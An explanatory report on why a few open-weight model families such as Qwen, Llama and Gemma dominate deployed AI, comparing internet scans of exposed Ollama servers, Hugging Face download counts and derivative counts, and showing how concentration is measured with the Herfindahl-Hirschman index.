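# Why a few open-weight model families dominate deployed AI systems, and what follows

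## What a model family is and how it reaches a computer

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computer. Meta, Google, the Chinese company Alibaba and many smaller developers release such models, and most people get them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files. The site now holds more than 3 million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Hugging Face's autumn survey. But most of the copies people run descend from a few families, including Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma.

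Download counts are a first indication of how unevenly people choose models. Hugging Face's summer survey, as 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks and found that these 2,875 different models together accounted for 49.6% of downloads, though they were only about 0.15% of the 1.88 million models on the site at the time. Hugging Face's spring survey (2026) attributed the same 49.6% to just 200 models, probably by mistake, and the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) repeated the claim.

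Security researchers worry about this kind of sameness. They borrow the farming term "monoculture" for a population of systems so alike that one flaw can affect most of them. When an attack built on one model also succeeds against another, they call it "transfer". How much either idea applies to open-weight models depends on what the copies have in common, which depends on how people make them.

### Parameters and open weights

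A language model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer adjusts billions of them until the model predicts text well. Afterwards they stay fixed, and a fairly short program uses them to turn a prompt into an answer, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The "8B" in Llama-3.1-8B stands for roughly eight billion parameters. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model without the developer, so the developer cannot repair or recall the copies that people already have.

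Most of these models do not meet the standard for open-source AI, though many people call them open source. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that also covers training code and information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with this definition and found that none supplies the data recipe it requires. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's ranking carry a licence approved by the Initiative, but a licence only determines what users may do with the weights. In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of about 1,500 leading open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) consider "open-weight" the most precise term because they count any weights available on Hugging Face, regardless of the licence or what the developer discloses.

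When training data is undisclosed, a company that builds on someone else's weights takes over choices it cannot inspect. If the model behaves oddly, perhaps because of a flaw shared by other models built on the same weights, the company usually cannot look for the cause in the training data. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

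### Derivatives and families

Most people who publish a model start from an existing one, called the base model, and make a derivative, because training a model from scratch takes a great deal of computing power. The usual method is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Another method, which takes less computing power, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that works alongside them. People also merge models by combining their parameters, or compress a model so that it needs less memory. In every case the derivative keeps much of what its base model learned. Developers also make derivatives of their own models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answers questions and follows instructions, is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, which only continues text.

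Repeated fine-tuning produces something like a family tree. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines the root as a pretrained model that nobody has fine-tuned. Every other model has exactly one parent and is made by fine-tuning that parent's parameters. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, shows a tree that begins with IBM's granite-3.1 and has 146 derivatives, many of them by outside developers. Real trees are messier than the formal definition because merged models have several parents and some intermediate models are never made public.

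A model family, or lineage, comprises the models that one developer releases under one name and everything that others derive from them, so it is broader than one tree. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 belong to the same family, although Alibaba trained them separately and they share no parameters. They may still resemble each other because the same team made both with similar data and methods. A flaw in particular parameters passes from parent to child within a tree, but a flaw that comes from the developer's data or habits could appear across the whole family.

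A model's name can mislead readers about its origins. To make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the Chinese company DeepSeek took one of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on answers generated by its own, much larger model, R1. ("Distill" refers to training one model on another's outputs.) The model's style of reasoning comes from DeepSeek, but its parameters descend from Alibaba's. Hugging Face's metadata did little to clarify this. In March 2025, the base model field was empty, while the architecture field read "Qwen2ForCausalLM".

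Researchers handle such cases differently. *State of AI* (2026) studies traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models. It ranks "model families" by the organisation that published them, which would put the distilled model under DeepSeek. Longpre and colleagues sometimes credit the uploader and sometimes the developer of the base model, and they regard both choices as valid. Grouping models by publisher may well be right for studying who has influence over users, but grouping them by descent is better for studying inherited weaknesses, and would make this model a Qwen.

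The choice of definition can change the apparent size of a family by a factor of two. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, or over 200,000 when including every model with a Qwen tag. In August, its summer survey reported 151,448, as quoted by Constellation Research. The same month, Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000. Lambert and Brand use a stricter rule, identifying derivatives by the tag in which an uploader names the parent model and excluding those with five downloads or fewer, as well as copies merely repackaged for personal computers.

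### From the developer to the user's machine

Many people run those repackaged copies at home. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B, shows how they come about. The team decided what the model would learn and how large it would be, and chose the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify the model and sell products based on it. On 5 March 2025 the team created a page for the weights on Hugging Face.

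Hugging Face sets the rules for what people may upload, and it designs the search results and the list of trending models through which many users find models. It also links derivatives to their base models, although it depends on uploaders for much of that information. Lambert and Brand point out that substantial traffic can also run through other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope.

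At this stage QwQ-32B was too big for most home computers, and the reason is simple arithmetic. The memory that a model's parameters need, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers commonly release weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB and one with 32 billion takes 64 GB. Quantisation stores each parameter with fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. At an average of 4.8 bits the smaller model shrinks to about 4.8 GB and the larger one to about 19 GB, which fits on a gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory. (A running model needs some further memory for the text it is working on.)

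Most users leave the compression to someone else. On the day QwQ-32B's page appeared, three other accounts created pages for compressed versions: bartowski, an individual who converts a great many new models; lmstudio-community, which supplies files for the desktop program LM Studio; and Unsloth, which publishes compressed models and tools for fine-tuning. All three used GGUF, a format that packs a quantised model into a single file. Whoever makes the file chooses which compression settings to offer, such as the popular Q4_K_M, which averages between four and five bits per parameter. By 11 March the three pages had about 269,000 downloads in total, compared with 169,000 for the original weights. The counters count requests, so one person can add several by trying different settings, but a large part of the audience clearly got the model from an intermediary.

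QwQ-32B was typical in this. Longpre and colleagues looked at models released between August 2024 and August 2025 and credited each download to the account that had uploaded the file. lmstudio-community came first with 16.4% of downloads, ahead of DeepSeek's account with 9.6%. Hugging Face concludes that individuals and small groups who compress and redistribute models now steer much of what typical users can run. They influence which models are convenient to use, and in what form, but have little influence over a model's knowledge or behavior, which come with the weights.

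The user then needs a runtime, the software that loads the model file and answers requests. The free program llama.cpp reads GGUF files, and so do Ollama and LM Studio, which build on it and are easier to install. Companies that serve many users at once more often choose vLLM, which is designed mainly for powerful graphics processors in data centres. A runtime's maintainers decide which kinds of model it supports, so home users can be unable to run a new design until the maintainers add it. Ollama's maintainers also run a catalogue of models. A user who types a short model name gets whichever version the maintainers have assigned to that name, usually one with about four bits per parameter.

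The user still has to choose a model that fits the machine and decide who else may reach it. Some people connect their runtime to the public internet, deliberately or by mistake, which makes the computer what researchers call an exposed host. Many others never handle a model file and instead send their requests to a company that runs open-weight models on its own servers and charges by the token.

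Researchers can count models at several of these points, and the counts measure different things. A scan of the internet finds exposed hosts but misses every machine behind a firewall. Hugging Face counts downloads, which can overstate use because automated software fetches the same small models repeatedly. Downloads can also understate use, since a company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand servers adds only one to the total. A hosting service can report a model's token share, which is its share of all the units of text the service processes, but only for the service's own customers.

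### Measuring concentration

Whatever the unit, the result is a list of shares, and most studies reduce it to a single number. Economists have long used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, to describe how far a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large shares far more weight than small ones. The index is 1 when one family has the entire share and approaches 0 when very many families have equal shares. Some authors write shares as percentages, which makes the maximum 10,000.

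Suppose one family accounts for 50% of all copies, another for 20%, a third for 10%, and twenty small families for 1% each. The index is then 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 20 × 0.0001 = 0.302, which means that two copies picked at random have a 30.2% chance of belonging to the same family. Ecologists apply the same idea to species with the Simpson index. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) applies a version of that index to the grammar and vocabulary of language models. That version measures the chance that two random draws differ in kind, which is 69.8% in the example above.

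The effective number of families is one divided by the index, or about 3.3 (1 / 0.302). The population has 23 families, but it is as concentrated as a population with 3.3 families of equal size.

The result depends heavily on how a researcher draws the boundaries, as the same imaginary population shows:

| Grouping | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of 50%, 20%, 10% and twenty of 1% | 0.302 | 3.3 |
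| The 10% family turns out to derive from the 50% family | 0.402 | 2.5 |
| The 50% family counts as two versions of 25% each | 0.177 | 5.6 |
| The twenty small families are missing from the data | 0.469 | 2.1 |

The copies are the same in every row. The second row is a small example of the DeepSeek and Qwen problem, and the last shows a common defect in published data. OpenRouter, for instance, gave Lambert and Brand only the ten most-used open models for each month.

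Some studies calculate the effective number from entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess which family a random copy belongs to, using the formula exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ), where ln is the natural logarithm. The result equals the reciprocal of the HHI when shares are equal, but is higher when they are unequal because entropy gives small families more weight. For the imaginary population, it is 6.2 instead of 3.3. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), which examines requests to hosted open-weight models, reports an entropy effective number of 6.55 for 16 families and an HHI of 0.202, whose reciprocal is only about 5. The reciprocal of the HHI is easier to interpret for shared failures because it is based directly on the chance that two copies come from the same family.

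## What scans of exposed servers show

Scanning the internet is the most direct way to see which models people have installed, because researchers can query the machines themselves. In the largest scan that ranked model families, Llama came first, Qwen2 second and Gemma2 third. This is good evidence about exposed Ollama servers, but much weaker evidence about company servers and home computers, which scans rarely reach.

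### How a scan finds a model server

A scanner first tries to connect to many internet addresses through the ports (numbered channels) that model servers usually use. Ollama's default is port 11434, but many operators change it. Censys, which scans the internet continuously, checks all 65,535 ports. In its *Ollama Drama*, more than 25% of the about 10,600 servers identified with high confidence as Ollama used a port other than the default.

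A scanner looks for identifying text, such as a reply that contains "Ollama is running", and then requests the list of models, because an open port alone does not prove that a model is behind it. *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a survey of devices at the edges of networks that use the newer IPv6 addresses, required evidence of both the program and a model, and confirmed only one exposed Ollama server.

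Ollama returns its list of models without asking for a password. *List models*, a page of Ollama's official documentation, shows that each entry gives the model's name, size in bytes, file format, family, approximate number of parameters and quantisation level. The page's example is a Gemma 3 model with 4.3 billion parameters, quantised to Q4_K_M and 3.3 GB in size. Each entry also includes a digest, a code computed from the model's contents, so two hosts that return the same digest hold identical copies. A single request therefore gives a researcher nearly everything needed to classify a host's models, but it doesn't show who uses them or for what.

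By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. An operator can open it to the internet by changing one setting, or do so by accident. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how accidental exposure happens with Docker, which runs software in self-contained packages. The example command in Ollama's Docker instructions makes the port reachable from outside, and the common Linux firewall ufw does not block the traffic because Docker routes it around the firewall.

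### The largest study

The ranking comes from *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of Censys and SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne. Over 293 days, mostly in 2025, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries. That is about 24,700 observations a day, so at most that many hosts could have been visible on an average day.

A small group of hosts appeared in the scans almost all the time. About 13% of hosts, roughly 23,000, appeared in more than 100 observations each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. Another 36% appeared only once and accounted for less than 1%. Some of the hosts seen once may be computers already counted under another address, since many home internet providers change their customers' addresses from time to time.

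Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 kept the same ranks whether SentinelLABS counted observations, hosts or host-days (the number of days on which each host appeared). The method could easily have changed the order, because persistent hosts account for about three quarters of observations but only 13% of hosts. Neither persistent nor short-lived hosts can therefore be solely responsible for the order. Each family's share may still differ a good deal from one method to another.

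Counting individual copies of models would have been riskier because a few hosts account for a disproportionate share of all copies and of the variety of families. The average number of models per observation rose from three in March to four by the last months of the year, but 1.46% of hosts carried 20 or more.

Many hosts also list more than one family. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts, or 52% of the hosts with several families, which implies that about 78,000 hosts, or 45% of the total, had at least two. The families' shares of hosts therefore add up to more than 100%, so they can't go directly into the HHI formula to get an effective number of families. They still help show how far a flaw could reach, because a host with both Llama and Qwen2 may be vulnerable to a flaw in either.

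More than 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, a model's ability to request actions from other software, such as searching a database or running a program. SentinelLABS treats this as a sign that the hosts are connected to outside systems, and it considers tool access without proper authentication the most severe risk it found. But according to Ollama's *API*, an older copy of the documentation for programmers, the program that sends a request also supplies the list of available tools, and the model's reply names the ones to use. An advertised capability therefore shows that an installed model can select tools, but not that the host has any connected. The share of hosts with connected tools could be much lower than 48%.

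### Scattered hosts, few suppliers

SentinelLABS calls the overall pattern a "governance inversion". Thousands of people and small organisations are responsible for the running systems, but they all depend on a few model families from a small number of labs. SentinelLABS says traditional governance assumes the opposite, with a few central operators and many suppliers.

The scan supports the first half of this argument well. By one classification, 56% of hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. By another, 32% were on telecom and residential networks, the same share as on the largest cloud companies' networks. The researchers could not classify 16% to 19% of hosts. A cloud company can shut down a customer's dangerous server, but perhaps nobody can shut down a computer in someone's home, or even find its owner.

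The second half depends on the family ranking and on what "dependence" means. The labs chose the training data and the design, so their decisions affect every copy, but they cannot repair those copies after release. SentinelLABS therefore argues for monitoring released models and for agreed ways to report flaws and coordinate the response. It is especially worried about a flaw in the handling of one compressed format, Q4_K_M, because nearly half of the hosts had models in it.

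### What the ranking counts as a family

SentinelLABS describes its result as a ranking of lineages, but the labels may not show which models others were derived from. Ollama's documentation defines the family field only as the "primary model family" and gives "llama" as an example. That could refer to a model's developer, its parent model, or its architecture (the design of its network).

The names in the ranking seem to refer to model architectures. Qwen2 and Gemma2 have generation numbers, but "Llama" doesn't, even though Meta has released several generations. The missing number would make sense for an architecture label, because Meta kept much the same design through Llama 3. Alibaba also used the Qwen2 design for Qwen2.5, which is why Hugging Face listed DeepSeek's distilled version of a Qwen2.5 model as "Qwen2ForCausalLM". The example in Ollama's documentation fits less well, because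 it labels a Gemma 3 model "gemma".

If the label does record architecture, it agrees with descent in some cases and not in others:

| Model | Likely label by architecture | Family by descent | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama | Llama | Meta |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2 | Qwen | DeepSeek |
| Mistral 7B | Llama | Mistral | Mistral |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 | Qwen | Alibaba |

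Mistral 7B can be miscounted as a Llama model. The French company Mistral trained it separately, so it contains none of Meta's parameters, but its design is so close to Llama's that llama.cpp can run it with the same code. Qwen can instead be undercounted, because a label for one generation leaves out the others.

Grouping by descent would therefore take some hosts away from Llama and add some to Qwen. The change would be smaller than the number of Mistral and Qwen3 copies suggests, since a host with both Mistral 7B and a real Llama model would still count for Llama. The ranks alone don't show whether Qwen would overtake Llama. Gemma's third place is also uncertain, because other generations of Gemma would add to its count but Mistral would become a separate competitor. A ranking by publisher would change the order again, because DeepSeek's distilled models would count for DeepSeek instead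 of Qwen or Llama.

These changes mostly move hosts among a handful of large developers, so the finding that a few families dominate is more reliable than their ranking. The architecture label also helps show which models a software bug could affect. A bug in code written for Llama's design could affect Mistral 7B, whereas undesirable behavior that Llama acquired in Meta's training would not pass to Mistral 7B through the shared design.

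### Other scans and their totals

*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of software. The researchers used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to search for 15 programs by their usual ports, page titles and other signs. By 20 April 2025 they had identified 320,102 exposed services. (Parts of the paper give 320,012, but the counts for each program add up to the higher number.) Ollama accounted for 155,423 of the services, vLLM for 6,077 and llama.cpp for 4,234.

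The total includes 24,531 installations of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool, and 37,242 of Open WebUI, a chat interface that people often install alongside Ollama, so it is not a count of separate model servers. An installation that combines Open WebUI and Ollama can count twice. The total also includes 6,206 services under the domain nellasushi.es that came from only two internet addresses. Hou and colleagues attribute such clusters to automated hosting that reuses the same setup, though decoy servers might produce a similar pattern.

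Hou and colleagues then tested a sample of 384 Ollama services. About 75% returned their model list without a login, and 57% responded to requests to generate text. In a sample of 362 vLLM services, fewer than 3% responded to any of the requests tested. A study of model families based on openly readable model lists will therefore cover mostly Ollama services, even when other runtimes are present. Hou and colleagues did not count the models or families in the lists, so their results cannot confirm or correct the SentinelLABS ranking.

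Later scans have produced very different totals. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives one of the lower ones. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, cites a much higher estimate from the security company Cyera in its warning *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026). In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the blogger insecurestack repeated a search that Cisco's Talos security group had made seven months earlier with Shodan, another search engine for devices. Cornelißen reports the most recent count, by the security company Rapid7.

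| Count | Date | Exposed Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, using FOFA | April 2025 | 155,423 |
| Cisco Talos, using Shodan | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | total over 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | about 12,000 |
| insecurestack, using Shodan | April 2026 | more than 25,000 |
| Cyera, cited by ThaiCERT | May 2026 | more than 300,000 |
| Rapid7, cited by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | 7,675 |

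The counts differ partly because they cover different periods. SentinelLABS's total includes every host that appeared at any time, but its daily average of at most 24,700 is close to the Shodan result from April 2026. The counts also depend on how well a scanner identifies Ollama. insecurestack thinks that part, but not all, of the 22-fold increase between the two Shodan searches came from Shodan getting better at this.

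Decoy servers can also distort scan results. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* relays Rapid7's warning to leave likely decoys out of exposure counts. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, vLLM and LiteLLM. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests were for model lists, version numbers and similar information. A researcher who mistook a decoy for a real server would record whatever models its operator had chosen to list.

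Exposure as a whole is probably growing. Censys counted 164,088 addresses with exposed AI software in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*). But 113,926 of the July addresses ran n8n, which is a workflow automation program, not a model server. Another scan, by Mysterium VPN, found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, of which only 2% required an HTTP login (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*). Reports of these newer scans cover exposure and break-ins rather than model families, so the 2025 ranking remains the most detailed, although developers have released many models since then.

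### From exposed servers to deployment at large

These counts exclude companies' private servers but can include a rented server that a student forgot to switch off. They also miss most laptops, because Ollama's default setting makes them unreachable from the internet. In Hou and colleagues' data, Ollama outnumbers vLLM by about 26 to 1, but the ratio may largely reflect who leaves servers open and how easily FOFA can recognise each runtime. It would be a poor estimate of how much work each runtime does.

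The missing machines would matter less if people who expose their servers chose the same models as everyone else. That is fairly plausible for other Ollama users, who rely on the same catalogue and often have similar hardware, but less so for companies with data-centre processors, which can run far larger models. Carelessness could also be related to the choice of model. Most of the text examples in the older Ollama documentation use llama3.2, so someone who copies a command, tries it once and leaves the server running adds a host to Llama's count. More experienced operators may change models more often and be more likely to secure their servers. Both tendencies would make Llama look more popular in a scan than it is elsewhere.

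A server's model list shows what is on its disk, which can include models people have stopped using but not deleted. A family that was popular early can keep a high rank after its users have moved on. SentinelLABS partly addresses this with a "running share", the proportion of hosts that were actively serving models at the time of the scan. Hosts on telecom and residential networks had more models on average than those at small cloud providers, but a lower running share. The running share is only a snapshot, because Ollama by default unloads a model five minutes after the last request. About 5,000 hosts combined broad capabilities with 87% average uptime, and they were running an average of 1.8 models. Ranking families on these hosts alone would come closer to measuring use.

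A server's owner may not have chosen every model on its list, because anyone who can reach an open Ollama server can usually add models to it. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 4,209 of its 7,675 servers, or 54.8%. The lists on 3,091 of them contained markers, some with the server's own address in the name, and 1,817 had models loaded from a bare internet address. One person with an automated tool can put the same model on thousands of servers, which would make owners' choices look more concentrated in a few families than they were. Model names are also unreliable, since 1,190 servers listed gpt-4o, gpt-4 or claude-3-opus, which are closed models that nobody can download. Cornelißen suspects that these were small models under false names.

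Some entries in a server's model list are for models that run on Ollama's own computers. In Rapid7's scan, 79% of the servers listed at least one of these models, which have the tag "cloud". The list has separate fields for a remote model's name and address, so researchers can exclude these entries when the fields are filled in. Researchers who leave them in will count one centrally run model as thousands of separate installations.

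## What downloads and derived models show

Qwen now has more derivatives than any other family. Hugging Face's autumn survey, published on 30 November 2026, counts more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, as 凤凰网 reports, up from 151,448 in August. Qwen also leads in downloads, whereas Llama came first in the scans of exposed servers. Timing explains part of the difference, because the scans took place mostly in 2025 and Llama led in total downloads until the end of that summer. The two kinds of evidence also cover different people, since Hugging Face doesn't count models installed from Ollama's own catalogue.

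Qwen's lead in downloads is well established, but estimates of its share vary widely. Two counts ending within weeks of each other, in August and September 2025, put that share at 4.6% and 29%. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in which models are included and who gets credit when people download a copy of a model.

### What a download counter records

Lambert and Brand define a download as any web request to the servers that hold a model's files. The same counter rises when a person clicks a button, when an application loads the model each time it starts, and when a script tests new code. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the company does not remove repeated downloads by the same user from its figures.

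Much of the repetition comes from automated tests. Programmers often test their software automatically after every change, and software that runs models needs a model to test with. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone uses but that vLLM's testing system downloads automatically. A test machine usually starts empty and downloads the model each time, whereas a company's server can store a copy and use it for months.

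In March 2025, the highest all-time public download count for a single model was 2.17 billion, according to a dataset published with *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), a project to map how models descend from one another. Longpre and colleagues, who count at most one download per user per day, report about the same total, 2.2 billion, for 851,000 models combined between June 2020 and August 2025.

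Hugging Face publishes one download counter for the last 30 days and another for all time. The 30-day counter can fall when a busy day drops out of the window, which probably explains the declines that puzzled a researcher in *Model download statistics*, a thread on the company's forum. The all-time counter should only rise, but another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, reports that the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 6,692,783 to 5,999,035 over five days in June 2026. A counting fault or the removal of bot downloads could cause such a drop. Either would affect the recent monthly figures that Lambert and Brand calculate by subtracting one all-time total from the next.

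Longpre and colleagues also ignore downloads of any model more than a year old. They argue that automated software soon accounts for most of an old model's downloads, and that a better model has usually appeared by then. The rule removes a lot of noise but must also remove some real use. Llama 3.1, for instance, drops out of the data in July 2025, although Llama models as a whole still had about 25 million downloads a month the following winter.

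The choice of which models to include matters at least as much. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of lifetime downloads and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's report on Hugging Face's summer survey. Many of the small ones are embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers used for searching by meaning, not for writing answers. No model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). A ranking of the whole site is therefore a poor guide to the families used in chatbots and coding assistants.

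Lambert and Brand exclude embedding models and image generators from their survey. Small models also dominate the downloads they count, though less extremely, with models under 10 billion parameters accounting for about three quarters of the total.

### How the lead passed from Mistral to Llama to Qwen

In the first years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, no family led for long. Meta's first Llama models and Mistral's early releases were the usual starting points through most of 2023. By January 2024, 58% of new derivatives came from European models, chiefly Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and the more popular Llama 3.1 in July, and its share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August.

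Llama did not take the lead in total downloads until the first quarter of 2025, when developers were already moving to Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had released in September 2024. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, the same month Meta released Llama 4. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million.

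Those totals go back to November 2023, so they understate how far people's current choices had shifted. In the six months after Qwen caught up with Llama, Qwen gained about 617 million downloads and Llama about 152 million, a ratio of four to one. But people were still downloading Llama models about 25 million times a month. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an earlier publication of the same project, declared that 2025 "saw the end of Llama", which was premature as a description of use.

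Qwen's monthly lead also varied. In December 2025 Qwen had 87.5 million downloads, and eight other developers had 61.3 million combined. In February 2026 Qwen had 153.6 million, more than twice the 71.2 million of eight other developers combined, but Lambert and Brand warn that Alibaba's release of Qwen3.5 that month may have exaggerated the gap. The eight developers they name for December do not include Google, which had nearly twice as many downloads as Meta in 2026, according to Hugging Face figures that Fortune reported. Including Google's Gemma models would narrow Qwen's lead, perhaps considerably.

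The method behind the curve also changes in August 2025. Until then, Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the daily figures. From that month on, they added unfiltered downloads to the filtered total, so part of the later acceleration may come from the looser rule. The change is unlikely to explain Qwen's lead, because it also applied to Llama, and Qwen gained four times as much. The sixfold growth in all tracked downloads in a year, from 339 million to 2.04 billion, is less reliable than that lead.

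Lambert and Brand also give a larger total for the same models and period, more than 3 billion downloads, without explaining the difference. Qwen's share is 46% of the smaller total but at most 31% of the larger one. Qwen's and Llama's shares alone keep the effective number of families below four if the smaller total is right, but the number could be as high as eight if the larger one is. 46% is probably the better estimate, because the smaller total is the sum of the regional figures, which fit the figures for individual families.

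### Qwen's share of new derivatives

Qwen's rise looks even steeper when measured by derived models. Lambert and Brand report that its share of new derivatives grew from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. But they also describe an "equilibrium" between May 2025 and March 2026, with Qwen at "40% or more" and growing slowly.

Both statements can be true if 40% was roughly the lowest monthly share in that period and 69% was the share in one month near its end. The other figures for February fit this explanation. Chinese developers together had 70% of new derivatives and European ones 4%, which leaves about 26% for American developers, including 11% for Meta and roughly 10% for Google. Subtracting the 69% from the Chinese total leaves only about 1% for DeepSeek and every other Chinese developer. But an increase from about 40% to 69% in nine months is fast, so February may have been exceptional,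 perhaps because of Qwen3.5. "More than 40%" is the safer description of the whole period.

The difference matters for estimates of concentration. A 69% share gives an effective number of about two families. If Qwen had 40%, Meta and Google had 10% each, and many small families shared the rest, the effective number could be as high as 5.5.

The date when Qwen took the lead in derivatives is also uncertain. Lambert and Brand say it became the most popular base as early as June 2024. But they attribute an outlier in that month mostly to spam that got past their minimum number of downloads, and they put Meta ahead for the second half of the year. Qwen's lasting lead therefore probably began some time after the release of Qwen2.5.

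It takes little effort to create a repository on Hugging Face (a page that holds the files of a model, dataset or application). In September 2026, programs that identify themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories there, according to 凤凰网. Most models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. A flaw in a popular Qwen model could therefore pass to thousands of derivatives that almost nobody runs. This makes the number of derivatives better evidence of what developers choose than of how many users a flaw could reach.

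Hugging Face's own surveys show steadier growth than the monthly shares. Its summer survey, quoted by Constellation Research, found 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026. The total rose from 151,448 in August to 170,000 by November, which is consistent with that rate. The increase from 113,000 in March to the August total is too large for that rate, so the spring survey probably used older data or a narrower counting rule.

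### Why concentration fell and then rose

Longpre and colleagues tracked downloads across the entire site over five years, including models for images, speech and search. They found that the concentration of downloads fell steeply, then began to rise again in 2025.

Until late 2022, three American companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, together had between 40% and 60% of downloads, and the 100 largest developers had more than 90%. Most of the popular models were small ones that classified text or made it searchable. Longpre and colleagues put the HHI in 2021 at around 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but these numbers seem to be swapped. The United States had more than 60% of downloads, which alone adds at least 0.36 to the index for countries. If the numbers are swapped, the HHI for developers was around 0.3, which means an effective number of about 3.3 developers.

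The release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, changed this in late 2022. Thousands of people made adapters for particular artistic styles, and image generators of its type went from less than 1% of downloads to 20% within a year. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 grew from 20% to more than 50%. Companies' share fell from about 70% before 2023 to 37% in 2025.

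Some of this dispersal may not be real. Longpre and colleagues tried to credit downloads to the developer of the base model, but they recorded which base model each model came from only for the 2,875 most popular models, which account for about half of downloads. Less popular adapters could therefore appear as the work of many independent developers even when they all depended on Stable Diffusion.

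The HHI started to rise in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen gained share. Longpre and colleagues show the later values only in a graph, but their list of the ten largest accounts allows an estimate. Among models released in the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had 16.4% of downloads, DeepSeek 9.6% and the tenth account 2.2%. Since no smaller account can have had more than 2.2%, the HHI must lie between about 0.046 and 0.057, which gives an effective number of 18 to 22 accounts. By this measure, concentration was still far below its 2021 level, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because the recent one credits downloads to whoever uploaded the file.

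Language models seem to follow a different trend from the site as a whole. They accounted for only about a fifth of the 2025 downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined, so a single family could come to dominate language-model downloads without making the whole site look very concentrated. Concentration among language models is the more relevant measure for most of the risks that a shared language model might create.

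### Uploader or original developer

To credit a download of bartowski's compressed copy of QwQ-32B to Alibaba instead of bartowski, a researcher looks up the model that bartowski named as the base, then that model's base, and so on until there is no earlier model. The researcher credits the download to the developer of this last model, called the root.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) applies this rule to language models. Its figures deserve some caution because the publication is automated, but they show how much the rule can matter. In September 2026, downloads of copies on other accounts made up 38% of the downloads credited to Qwen, 70% of those credited to Mistral and 8% of those credited to OpenAI. A ranking by uploader would therefore undercount Mistral much more than OpenAI.

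| Count | Models included | Who gets the credit | Qwen's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, year to August 2025 | all kinds, released within that year | uploader | 4.6% |
| The Stochastic Parrot, September 2025 | language models | developer of the root | 29% |
| The Stochastic Parrot, September 2026 | language models | developer of the root | 51% |

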